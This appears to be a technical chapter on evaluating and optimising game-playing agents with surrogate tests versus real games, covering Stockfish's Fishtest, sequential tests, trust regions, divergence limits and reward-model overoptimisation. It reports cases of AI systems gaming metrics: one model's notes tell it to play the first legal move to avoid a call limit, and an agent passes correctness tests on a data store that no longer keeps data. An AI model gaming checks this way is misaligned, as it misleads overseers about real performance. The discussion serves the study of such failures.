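The change makes sense under these scoring rules. With ten moves left, a draw is worth more than playing on if the chance of delivering mate in time is below one half. In tournament chess, which has no fixed limit on game length, the same code would give up a winning advantage for a draw. Under Kolasani and colleagues' rules, the code would be useless because both players already get half a point when the game reaches the limit, so a losing player should try to reach it.

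Claude Opus 5 changed the value of a draw for a better reason that also applies in ordinary chess. Its engine values a draw at +120 centipawns when it is behind by 250 or more. In one held-out game, the engine was playing Black, was behind by 663 centipawns, and gave away its queen. After White's king captured the queen, Black had no legal move and was not in check, so the game was drawn by stalemate. A test that counts pieces but doesn't check for stalemate would score the queen sacrifice as a blunder.

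GPT-5.6 Luna reacted badly to a different limit, 64 calls per game. It kept running out, which counted as a loss. By checkpoint 20, its notes included an instruction to play the first legal move listed without comparing the options. It did so for 65% of its held-out moves, compared with less than 20% before. In one game it lost a knight on the third move as a result and allowed checkmate ten moves later. A developer who measured only the share of completed games might have mistaken this change for progress. It still ran out of calls in some games. Claude Fable 5 had the more useful idea of writing a helper that plays several moves per call.

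### Repetition and the fifty-move rule

Chess has two rules against endless games. One makes a game a draw if the same position keeps recurring. Under the other, a player may claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, and the game ends automatically after seventy-five. Two benchmarks that follow the rules of chess can therefore end the same game at different points, depending on whether a person or program claims the draw.

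*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that removing the repetition rules would not change whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play, because a player who can force a win can do so without returning to an earlier position. The rules do affect games between imperfect players. Without the move history in their prompts, the models Liu and colleagues tested had no way to detect that they were repeating positions, and games often ended in a draw by fivefold repetition. Liu and colleagues therefore added the last ten moves to the prompts.

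An evaluator that includes the fifty-move rule can cause trouble of its own. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to evolve game-playing programs in five independent runs. Each program has an evaluator, which estimates how good a position is, and a search method that looks ahead before choosing a move. To see how much the search helped in chess, they played the full program against its own heuristics without any search. A score above 50% means that looking ahead helped:

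| Simulated lines of play per move | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 68.1% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Run 4 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Average of all five runs | 56.5% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

The program from run 1 played worse when it looked further ahead than when it did not look ahead at all. Li and colleagues inspected its code and found a term that heavily discounts a winning position when there has been no capture for a long time. This is reasonable because such a game may be heading for a draw, but many wins require a long series of quiet moves. A shallow search covers only the first few of these moves, so the discount stays small, while a deeper search follows more of them and scores the win lower and lower. Eventually the program chooses to repeat moves or give endless checks instead, and the game ends in a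 draw anyway.

This explanation comes from reading the code. Removing the term and repeating the games would test it more directly. Still, the table shows that a test with few simulations can be misleading. Run 1 gained the most from search at 100 simulations and the least at 800 and 1,600. Over the five runs, the rank correlation between the gains at 100 and at 1,600 simulations is −0.2.

An average score can also hide that every game was a draw. Li and colleagues tested their search with a neural network in place of the evolved heuristics. In chess, the search scored exactly 50.0% against the same network without search, in every run and at every number of simulations, because the games stalled in repetitions. The same happened in checkers up to 400 simulations, but the score rose to 62.9% at 800 and 70.1% at 1,600, so a test that stopped at 400 would have missed the benefit of search.

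### Fast games first, slow games for what passes

Stockfish's developers rely on a quick test for nearly everything they do, and it works well. Their public testing system, Fishtest, runs on volunteers' computers. When someone proposes a change meant to make the engine stronger, the new version plays the current one in fast games, with 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move. A version that passes must pass again in slower games, with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

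The fast games have the real rules, a real clock and all the usual ways to win, lose and draw. They differ from the slow games only in thinking time. If both sides make 60 moves, a fast game lasts at most 32 seconds, while a slow one can last over three minutes.

Suppose that developers propose 1,000 useless changes, that each stage wrongly passes 5% of them, and that both stages need the same number of games. Testing every change in slow games would take as much computing time as 6,000 fast tests. With two stages, the developers run 1,000 fast tests and then 50 slow ones, which takes as much time as 1,300 fast tests. About 50 useless changes pass the first stage, but only two or three pass both. It is acceptable for the fast games to pass useless changes fairly often because each of those changes must still pass a slow test.

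The slow games are also new games, so they act as a held-out evaluation and remove much of the optimizer's curse.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Most proposed changes turn out to be clearly useless long before a fixed-length test would end, so Fishtest uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which checks the evidence as the games come in. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the new version is no better and that it is better by a certain amount.

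As a simple example, ignore draws and suppose the new version wins either $p_0 = 50\%$ of its games or $p_1 = 60\%$. After $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, the test calculates how much more probable these results are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and takes the logarithm:

$$L = w \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + \ell \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = 0.182\,w - 0.223\,\ell .$$

Each win adds 0.182 and each loss subtracts 0.223. If the developers accept a 5% chance of error in either direction, the change passes when $L$ reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and fails when $L$ falls to −2.94. Until then, the games continue:

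| Wins | Losses | L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 3.10 | Pass |
| 60 | 40 | 2.01 | Continue |
| 90 | 60 | 3.02 | Pass |
| 73 | 73 | −2.98 | Fail |

Stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant would produce too many false positives, because a useless change gets a new chance to look good after every game. The sequential test avoids this by passing a change only when the results are at least 19 times as probable if the change is good as they are if it is useless. A useless change is therefore at most 1/19 as likely to pass as a good one, so its probability of passing is at most 1/19, or 5.3%.

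This sequential test takes about 130 games on average if one of the two hypotheses is true. A test with a fixed number of games and the same error rates needs about 265. The sequential test takes longest when the truth lies between the hypotheses, but even then it averages a little over 210 games.

Real improvements to Stockfish are much smaller than this. Developers measure them in Elo, a scale of playing strength on which a two-point lead means an expected score of 50.3%. If half the games are draws, a test with a fixed number of games and 5% error rates needs about 163,000 games to distinguish a two-point gain from no gain. A sequential test needs roughly half as many on average. Fishtest reduces the noise further by playing each opening twice with the colours swapped and evaluating the two games as a pair.

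The test is used to decide whether a change is good, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the improvement. In the example, a version that wins its first 17 games passes with a measured win rate of 100%, although its true rate may be 60%. Changes that pass quickly were often lucky, so their measured gains tend to be too high.

### Equal positions or equal time

Many experiments give each program a fixed number of positions to search instead of a time limit. This makes the results reproducible, because they don't depend on how fast or busy the computer is. But, like the Hex surrogate without a clock, such a test overrates programs that are slow to search each position.

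Suppose a new evaluator adds 10 Elo points when both versions search the same number of positions, but makes the engine 20% slower. If doubling the engine's speed adds 60 points, the slowdown removes about 19. A test that fixes the number of positions searched would therefore show a 10-point gain, even though the engine would be about 9 points weaker in timed games.

For their main results, Li and colleagues gave every search method 50 milliseconds per decision, because a time limit penalises methods that do more work per step. They then repeated the comparison with 1,000 simulations per move, and their main findings held. This check is useful because agreement between the two comparisons means that a method doesn't lead only because its running time isn't counted.

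Singh and colleagues limited Stockfish to searching 20,000 positions per move, but the engines that the language models wrote could search as many as the models' calls and tool time allowed. In the game that ended in stalemate, Claude Opus 5's engine searched 225,000 per move. A model could therefore gain points by writing faster code, even if its engine evaluated positions no better.

### Why training loss is a poor guide to strength

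Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network. During training, developers can watch the network's loss, the average distance between its estimates and the target values over many recorded positions. Calculating the loss takes much less computation than playing games, which makes it an attractive surrogate, but a network with a lower loss can play worse for several reasons.

An engine choosing between moves, like a developer choosing between agents, needs the right order more than exact values. If a network overrates White by 30 centipawns in every position, its mean squared error is 900, but it still ranks the moves correctly. Another network that errs by 10 centipawns in a random direction has a mean squared error of only 100, yet it can pick the wrong move whenever two moves are less than 20 centipawns apart. (The constant error is not completely harmless. A draw is worth exactly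 zero, so the network would make White refuse some draws that White should accept.)

The loss also gives little weight to positions that the search reaches but recorded games rarely contain, such as those where a player has left a queen unprotected. It doesn't measure speed either. A larger network usually has a lower loss but takes longer to evaluate each position, and only games with a clock can show whether the lower loss is worth the extra time. Stockfish's developers therefore test new networks in games, as they do with other changes.

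Measures of move quality can diverge from game results in the same way. When Kolasani and colleagues showed o4-mini the earlier moves of the game, its rate of serious mistakes fell by 9.6 percentage points, but its score rose by only 3.4, or one extra win in 30 games.

### Changes that help only in fast games

A chess engine saves time by *pruning*, which means it stops examining moves that look bad. More aggressive pruning lets it look further ahead along the remaining lines. This can help in a fast game, where the engine would otherwise see very little. With more time, the engine sees far enough ahead anyway, and the extra depth no longer makes up for the occasional strong move it discards too early. Such a change may pass the fast stage and fail the slow one, which exists to catch changes that only help in fast games.

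Pure gains in speed also tend to matter less in slow games. Losses of speed do too, which creates a problem that the second stage cannot solve. In the example above, a better but slower evaluator lost 9 points overall because doubling the speed was worth 60. If doubling it is worth only 20 points in slow games, the slowdown takes away only 6 and the evaluator gains 4 overall. But it would fail in the fast games and never be tested in the slow ones. DreamTest similarly loses the failures that its world model misses.

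Developers who suspect that a change will do better with more time can skip the fast stage, though this takes more computing time. Even the slow stage is too fast for some search settings, whose effect depends strongly on thinking time. Stockfish's developers mark these settings in source code comments and ask anyone who wants to change them to test with at least 180 seconds per side plus 1.8 seconds per move, which is three times as long as in the slow stage and eighteen times as long as in the fast one.

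## Using the measured gap to limit the optimiser

Stockfish's developers know from experience which changes need slow games. A developer without that experience can measure the gap during the search and use it to decide how far the optimiser may go before the next real evaluation.

### Real gain divided by predicted gain

A *trust region* is the neighbourhood of the current solution in which an optimiser may rely on a surrogate. In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues adapted this idea from numerical optimisation to engineering design in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. For a game agent with numerical settings, such as the weights it uses to evaluate a position, the procedure has five steps:

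1. Set a maximum distance by which the settings may change.
2. Find the settings within that distance that score best on the surrogate.
3. Test the new agent in real games and divide the real gain by the predicted gain.
4. Keep the new agent if it did better than the current one in real games.
5. Increase the maximum distance if the ratio is high, reduce it if the ratio is low, and return to step 2.

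If $x$ stands for the current settings and $s$ for the change, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{R(x+s) - R(x)}{S(x+s) - S(x)} .$$

Suppose the surrogate predicts a rise from 50% to 62% and real games show 53%. The ratio of the actual gain to the predicted gain is 3/12, or 0.25. Alexandrov and colleagues give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds. Since 0.25 falls between them, the region would stay the same size, and the next step could be as long as this one. The region would shrink only if the developer had set the lower threshold above 0.25. A ratio above 1 never shrinks the region, because the step still produced a real gain, even though the surrogate underestimated it.

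The theory assumes exact scores, but win rates are noisy. If each agent plays 400 real games, the ratio in this example has a standard error of 0.29. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, which covers all three responses. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 3,500 games per agent.

Alexandrov and colleagues prove that the search approaches a point where no small change helps, though this may be only a local optimum. The proof assumes that the real score is smooth and that the surrogate matches its value and slope at the current settings. A developer can match the value by adding a constant to the surrogate, but matching the slope requires real tests of slightly different agents. *A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps* (Gratton and Vicente, 2012) shows how to keep the guarantee without derivatives.

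A wrong slope makes the method stall. In the Hex example, a surrogate without a clock always rewards longer thinking, even if the agent is already running out of time. Even short steps in that direction fail in real games, so the region shrinks towards zero. The agent doesn't get worse, but the developer may wrongly conclude that it can't be improved. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest treating a low ratio as a possible reason to switch to a more faithful surrogate, and a high ratio as a chance to try one that takes less compute.

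### Real evaluations during an evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm handles many candidates at once, so the developer also has to decide which of them get a real evaluation. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) studied this choice, which they call evolution control, in *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*. They found that evolution settles on the wrong solution if the surrogate has a false optimum, a peak that doesn't exist in the real score.

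*Approximate fitness functions*, Honda Research Institute Europe's patent on the method, describes a neural network that learned a two-dimensional test function from 600 points recorded in an earlier search. Evolution on the network ended at a false optimum. Adding 150 random points to the training data solved the problem, but in twelve dimensions, adding 450 random points to 1,000 recorded ones did not.

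The patent describes two forms of control. With controlled individuals, some candidates in every generation get a real evaluation. With controlled generations, all candidates get one, but only in some generations.

In the tests of controlled individuals, each generation had 12 candidates. Running the real evaluation on the candidates with the best surrogate scores worked much better than running it on random ones. When the network also learned from the new results, two real evaluations per generation were enough to get the best solution's score right on one test function, but finding a good solution took about six. An accurate final score therefore does not prove that the surrogate guided the search well.

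The patent's method for controlled generations divides the search into cycles of fixed length. The larger the surrogate's error against the real results in one cycle, the more generations get real evaluations in the next. Usually at least one generation per cycle gets them, since otherwise nobody would notice that the surrogate had become inaccurate. The rule depends on the search moving slowly enough for the error measured in one cycle to still apply in the next.

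Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, base the decision on ranking errors instead. Their optimiser is a version of CMA-ES, the algorithm that trained the Doom agent, and it uses only the order of the candidates. After each generation of real evaluations, they calculate the share $e$ of candidate pairs that the surrogate had put in the wrong order. The next surrogate then runs for

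$$\hat n = \left\lfloor 20 \cdot \frac{0.45 - e}{0.45} \right\rfloor$$

generations before the next real one. An error of 0.10 allows 15 generations, 0.30 allows 6, and 0.45 or more allows none, because random guessing would get half the pairs wrong.

On test functions with a single peak, the method needed between a third and half as many real evaluations as the same optimiser without a surrogate. The saving was smaller on functions with several peaks. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (2017) applies the same idea to another kind of surrogate and compares three measures of its error.

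One weakness of the rule for game agents is that, like rank correlation, it gives no extra weight to the top of the ranking. The surrogate from the first section that wrongly puts the worst of 100 agents first gets only 2% of pairs wrong, so the rule would still let the optimiser use it for 19 generations. The rule also reacts slowly, because Loshchilov and colleagues smooth the error by adding 20% of the new value to 80% of the old. If a surrogate with a smoothed error of 0.10 suddenly becomes no better than guessing, the smoothed error rises only to 0.18 at the next update, which still allows 12 generations. Noise in the real scores can make the limit too strict, because even a perfect surrogate then appears to misorder some pairs.

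Whatever the schedule, the developer should measure the error on candidates that the optimiser proposes. In the wing-design benchmark, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which flow simulations would fail. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 in cross-validation on the source data, but 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimisers' proposals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Short rollouts from real positions

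When the surrogate is a learned model of the game, a developer can limit how long the agent plays inside it. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) do this in *When to Trust Your Model*:

1. The agent plays in the real environment and stores the states it reaches.
2. The model learns from these records.
3. Starting from randomly chosen stored states, the agent plays $k$ steps in the model.
4. The agent learns from the imagined steps, then returns to the real environment.

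Since every imagined sequence starts from a real state, errors can compound over only $k$ steps.

Janner and colleagues prove that the real return is at least the model's return minus a term that grows with the model's error and with the change in policy. In their first bound, this term is smallest at a rollout length of $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all, because the bound rests on a pessimistic assumption about how the error grows as the policy changes. When they measured this growth, the error increased with distance from the policy that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. If the error on the new policy's own states is low enough, the term is smallest for short rollouts instead.

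On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gradually increasing $k$ from 1 to 15 gave the best results. Keeping $k$ at 1 gave much of the benefit, 200 did worse, and at 500 the model's predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method scored as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did without a model after 3 million.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that developers who trust their model often train on 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones, but still use real ones to counteract the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts rollouts based on an estimate of where the model is reliable.

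Short rollouts are weak in games with late endings, because a 15-step rollout from the opening never reaches a 300-half-move limit or a time-out. The agent learns about such endings only from stored late positions and from its own estimate of a position's value. If few of the real games end in a time-out, that estimate may be wrong even if each imagined step is accurate.

### Limits on distance from a starting policy

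A developer can also keep the optimised agent close to one that has already played many real games, as Kieto did for the ten-hero game. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi(x)$ are the probabilities of a choice $x$ under the old and new policies. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The optimiser then maximises the surrogate score minus a penalty proportional to the divergence, or stops when the divergence reaches a limit.

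A limit on KL divergence also limits how far the real win rate can fall, because no outcome's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the divergence over whole games is 0.02, the win rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. But the divergence adds up over the moves of a game, so a limit of 0.02 over 60 moves allows only about 0.0003 per move on average, which leaves little room for improvement.

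Larger limits give weak protection against rare exploits. Suppose the starting policy triggers a fault in the surrogate in one game in 1,000, and the new policy does so in 5% of games. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.15, less than the 0.19 produced by picking the better of two random candidates. Kwa and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for the heavy-tailed errors discussed in the first section, where a policy can reach an arbitrarily high surrogate score at an arbitrarily small divergence, with almost no real gain.

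Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes with distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with language models, not game agents. A *reward model* is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the real evaluation and trained others on its judgements to serve as surrogates. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. The divergence is then $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the real score, measured from that of an average answer, closely followed

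$$R = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The first coefficient, $a$, describes the initial benefit of selection, and $b$ how quickly the surrogate's errors reduce it. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 147 samples:

| Samples | d | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

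The curve is so flat near its peak that a developer doesn't need to find the exact best number of samples. Ten samples give 83% of the best possible gain, and 1,000 give 95%.

The formula is an empirical fit that Gao and colleagues chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples well. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) supports the general pattern but not this formula. It proves that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can lose real quality when $n$ is large, and proposes a more cautious method whose quality does not fall with more samples.

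Game agents may not follow such a smooth curve. In the first section's example with normal errors and no exploits, the winner's true quality is 0.92 to 0.95 times $d$ from 10 to 10,000 candidates, which is nearly a straight line with $b = 0$. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a curve fitted to the results for 10 and 100 candidates predicts a true quality of about 1.9 for 1,000 candidates, but the actual value is 0.84. A developer therefore cannot use the curve to skip real evaluations at higher pressure.

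### Two guarantees and their conditions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for surrogates that have the right game but the wrong rewards. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The total reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between the surrogate's direction and the real one is $\theta$, measured using only the changes in frequency that are possible in the game.

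The optimiser moves in small steps in whichever direction raises the surrogate reward fastest. At first it can move straight along the surrogate's direction. Once some frequency has fallen to zero, it cannot fall further, and the path bends. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the path and the surrogate's direction. As long as

$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ,$$

each step also raises the real reward. The optimiser should stop when this no longer holds. If $\theta$ is at most 30 degrees, it can continue until $\varphi$ reaches 60 degrees, where the surrogate reward rises half as fast per unit of distance as it did on the straight path.

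The developer must know an upper limit for $\theta$ without knowing the real reward exactly. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and the search stops early if it is too high. Even with the correct limit, the search may stop while the real reward is still rising, because the rule is designed for the worst reward within the angle. The rule could apply to the Planet Wars variants that score ships in reserve differently. It does not apply to the learned copy of Doom, because the copy's fireballs behaved differently from the real ones.

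Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a more accessible quantity, the correlation $r$ between surrogate and real rewards in the states and actions of a starting policy. They measure distance with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(\pi(x) - \pi_0(x))^2}{\pi_0(x)} .$$

For an agent that plays whole games, $x$ stands for a state and action, and the probabilities describe how often each policy gets there. If $G_S$ and $G_R$ are the surrogate and real gains over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the respective rewards under that policy, then

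$$G_R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_S - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The bound follows from splitting the standardised surrogate reward into $r$ times the real reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most this standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting this maximum increase from the surrogate gain and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

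The bound holds only if the correlation is positive and the new policy stays within situations the starting policy sometimes reaches. It can also underestimate the gain. In the normal example from the first section, where the correlation is 0.71, picking the best of four candidates gives a guaranteed gain of 0.32 standard deviations, while the actual average gain is 0.73. Beyond 12 candidates the bound guarantees no gain, although true quality keeps rising.

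The chi-squared divergence detects rare exploits better than the KL divergence does. When an exploit goes from appearing in 0.1% of games to 5%, the chi-squared divergence is 2.4, about seven times its value for picking the better of two candidates. The KL divergence is smaller for the exploit than for picking the better of two. In experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues generally got better real results by limiting the chi-squared divergence over visited states than by limiting the KL divergence over actions.

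### Cascades of evaluators

A *cascade* tests candidates in stages, using an evaluator that takes more compute at each stage and discarding the weakest candidates after each one. Stockfish's fast and slow games form a two-stage cascade. Akhbari describes another in AlphaEvolve, which drops weak programs after a test that takes little compute.

For the Hex developer from the first section, with 10,000 candidates and two-minute games, a cascade might look like this:

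| Stage | Candidates | Time per candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds | under 2 minutes |
| 20 real games | 100 | 40 minutes | 67 hours |
| 500 real games | 10 | 17 hours | 167 hours |

The whole cascade takes less than ten days on one machine. Playing 500 games with every candidate would take 19 years.

Later stages correct only the errors they do not share with earlier stages. If the 20 real games also run without a clock, the slow agents that passed the surrogate will pass the real games too.

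The developer can estimate how many good candidates the first stage rejects by sending a random sample of its rejects to the later stages. If none of 50 sampled rejects turns out to be good, the true share of good candidates among the rejects could still be as high as 5.8%, or more than 500 of the 9,900.

### Correcting the surrogate's average

Once the agent is fixed, a developer can combine many surrogate games with a few real ones to estimate its real score:

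$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(R_j - S_j\right).$$

The first term is the average result of $N$ surrogate games. The second is the average difference between real and surrogate results in $m$ pairs of games with the same openings and random seeds. On average, the second term cancels the surrogate's bias.

Suppose an agent wins 62.0% of 100,000 surrogate games. In 400 pairs, it wins 250 games in the surrogate (62.5%) and 214 in the real engine (53.5%), a difference of 9 points. Subtracting this difference from 62.0% gives a corrected estimate of 53.0%. If the two results differ in 52 of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.75 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 400 real games alone. Reaching 1.75 points with real games alone would take about 800 games.

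The correction works only if real and surrogate results are closely related. In an even match, it adds more noise than it removes if the two results differ in more than about a quarter of the pairs, and the developer is then better off using the real games alone.

AIVAT, introduced by Burch, Schmid and colleagues in 2016, reduces luck in poker results in a similar way. It starts from the actual winnings and makes a correction for each card dealt and each action by a player whose strategy is known. Each correction subtracts the estimated value of what happened and adds the average estimated value of everything that could have happened. The corrections average zero even if the value estimates are poor, so the result stays unbiased. Good estimates cancel much of the luck, and in no-limit poker AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed more than tenfold.

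The corrected estimate is unbiased only for a fixed agent, on games that were not used to choose that agent. A developer who subtracts the same 9 points from the next agent's surrogate score assumes that the gap has stayed the same, but further optimisation tends to increase it.

### A worked protocol

These methods can be combined in one procedure:

1. Fix the full evaluation path, including the value of every outcome channel. Divide the opponents, openings and random seeds into three sets, for training the surrogate, for checkpoints and for a sealed final test.
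2. Choose the levels of optimisation pressure in advance, for example 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. Count every candidate that the optimiser scores, including those in earlier generations.
3. Run the optimiser at the lowest level and take the agent with the highest surrogate score.
4. Play new checkpoint games with this agent and with the last accepted one, and calculate the real gain with a 95% interval.
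5. If the whole interval is above zero, accept the new agent and move to the next level. Otherwise stop and keep the last accepted agent.
6. Play the sealed games once, with the final agent and the starting agent, and report that result.

In the following invented example, both agents play 5,000 games at each checkpoint. Gains are in percentage points:

| Candidates | Predicted gain | Last accepted agent | New agent | Real gain | Ratio |
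|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50.2% | 54.1% | 3.9 ± 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 6 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 3.4 ± 1.9 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 56.4% | 56.9% | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 0.07 |

The developer stops at 1,000 candidates and keeps the agent found in the search over 100. The surrogate predicted its largest gain at the search size where the real gain was almost zero. The last interval still extends to a gain of 2.4 points, so the real score may not have peaked.

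The final agent wins 54.9% of the sealed games, and the starting agent wins 50.3%. The reported gain is therefore 4.6 points, less than the two accepted steps' combined gain of 7.3 points. Part of the shortfall may be luck, because the developer accepted those steps partly for their high measured gains. The sealed opponents are also new to the agent.

Paired games with the bias correction reduce the number of games each checkpoint needs. If a checkpoint fails, retraining the surrogate on the agent's own games, as in the Hearthstone search, may allow another attempt. The developer also has to allow for the number of checkpoints, because a useless change that passes each one 2.5% of the time has up to a 10% chance of passing at least one of four. Making the intervals about a quarter wider brings this overall chance back to 2.5%.

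### When the real checks become a target

Under this protocol, an optimiser with repeated access to real evaluations will start to exploit those too. The size of the effect depends on how many checks there are and how much information each one returns.

If all the agents tested at checkpoints are equally good and each plays 5,000 new games, the best of four measured scores will be too high by 0.7 points on average. With 1,000 checkpoints, it will be too high by 2.3 points, and with 1,000 checkpoints of 100 games each, by 16 points. The protocol limits this error by using few checkpoints with many games each, and it uses their results only to decide whether to continue. If the developer fixes all other choices in advance, including the optimiser's random seeds, four checkpoints can lead to only five final agents, the starting agent and one from each level. An optimiser that sees every real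 score and adapts to it can reach far more final agents.

New games do not help if the agent has adapted to its opponents, as the Connect 4 programs apparently did in Peng and Wang's experiments. The sealed set therefore needs new opponents, and it has to stay sealed. Akhbari describes how AIRA<sub>2</sub>, a system that automates machine-learning research, hides part of the data from its agents and its search until the run ends. Yang and colleagues grade each recommended wing without feeding the result back to the optimiser. If a developer sees a disappointing sealed result and resumes the search, those games have become checkpoint games, and the next final test needs new ones.

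Mistakes in the evaluation path affect scores even on sealed games. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. It describes an agent that had to speed up a data store and made it six times faster. The new version passed every correctness test but no longer kept any data. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program generated them again when asked. More tests with the same kind of values would not have revealed this.

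Krentsel and colleagues argue that developers generally cannot prove that either gap is closed in a changing world, and should use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the model and the tests. A tournament developer can do this by recording how every official game ends and adding any unexpected ending to the evaluation path before the next search.
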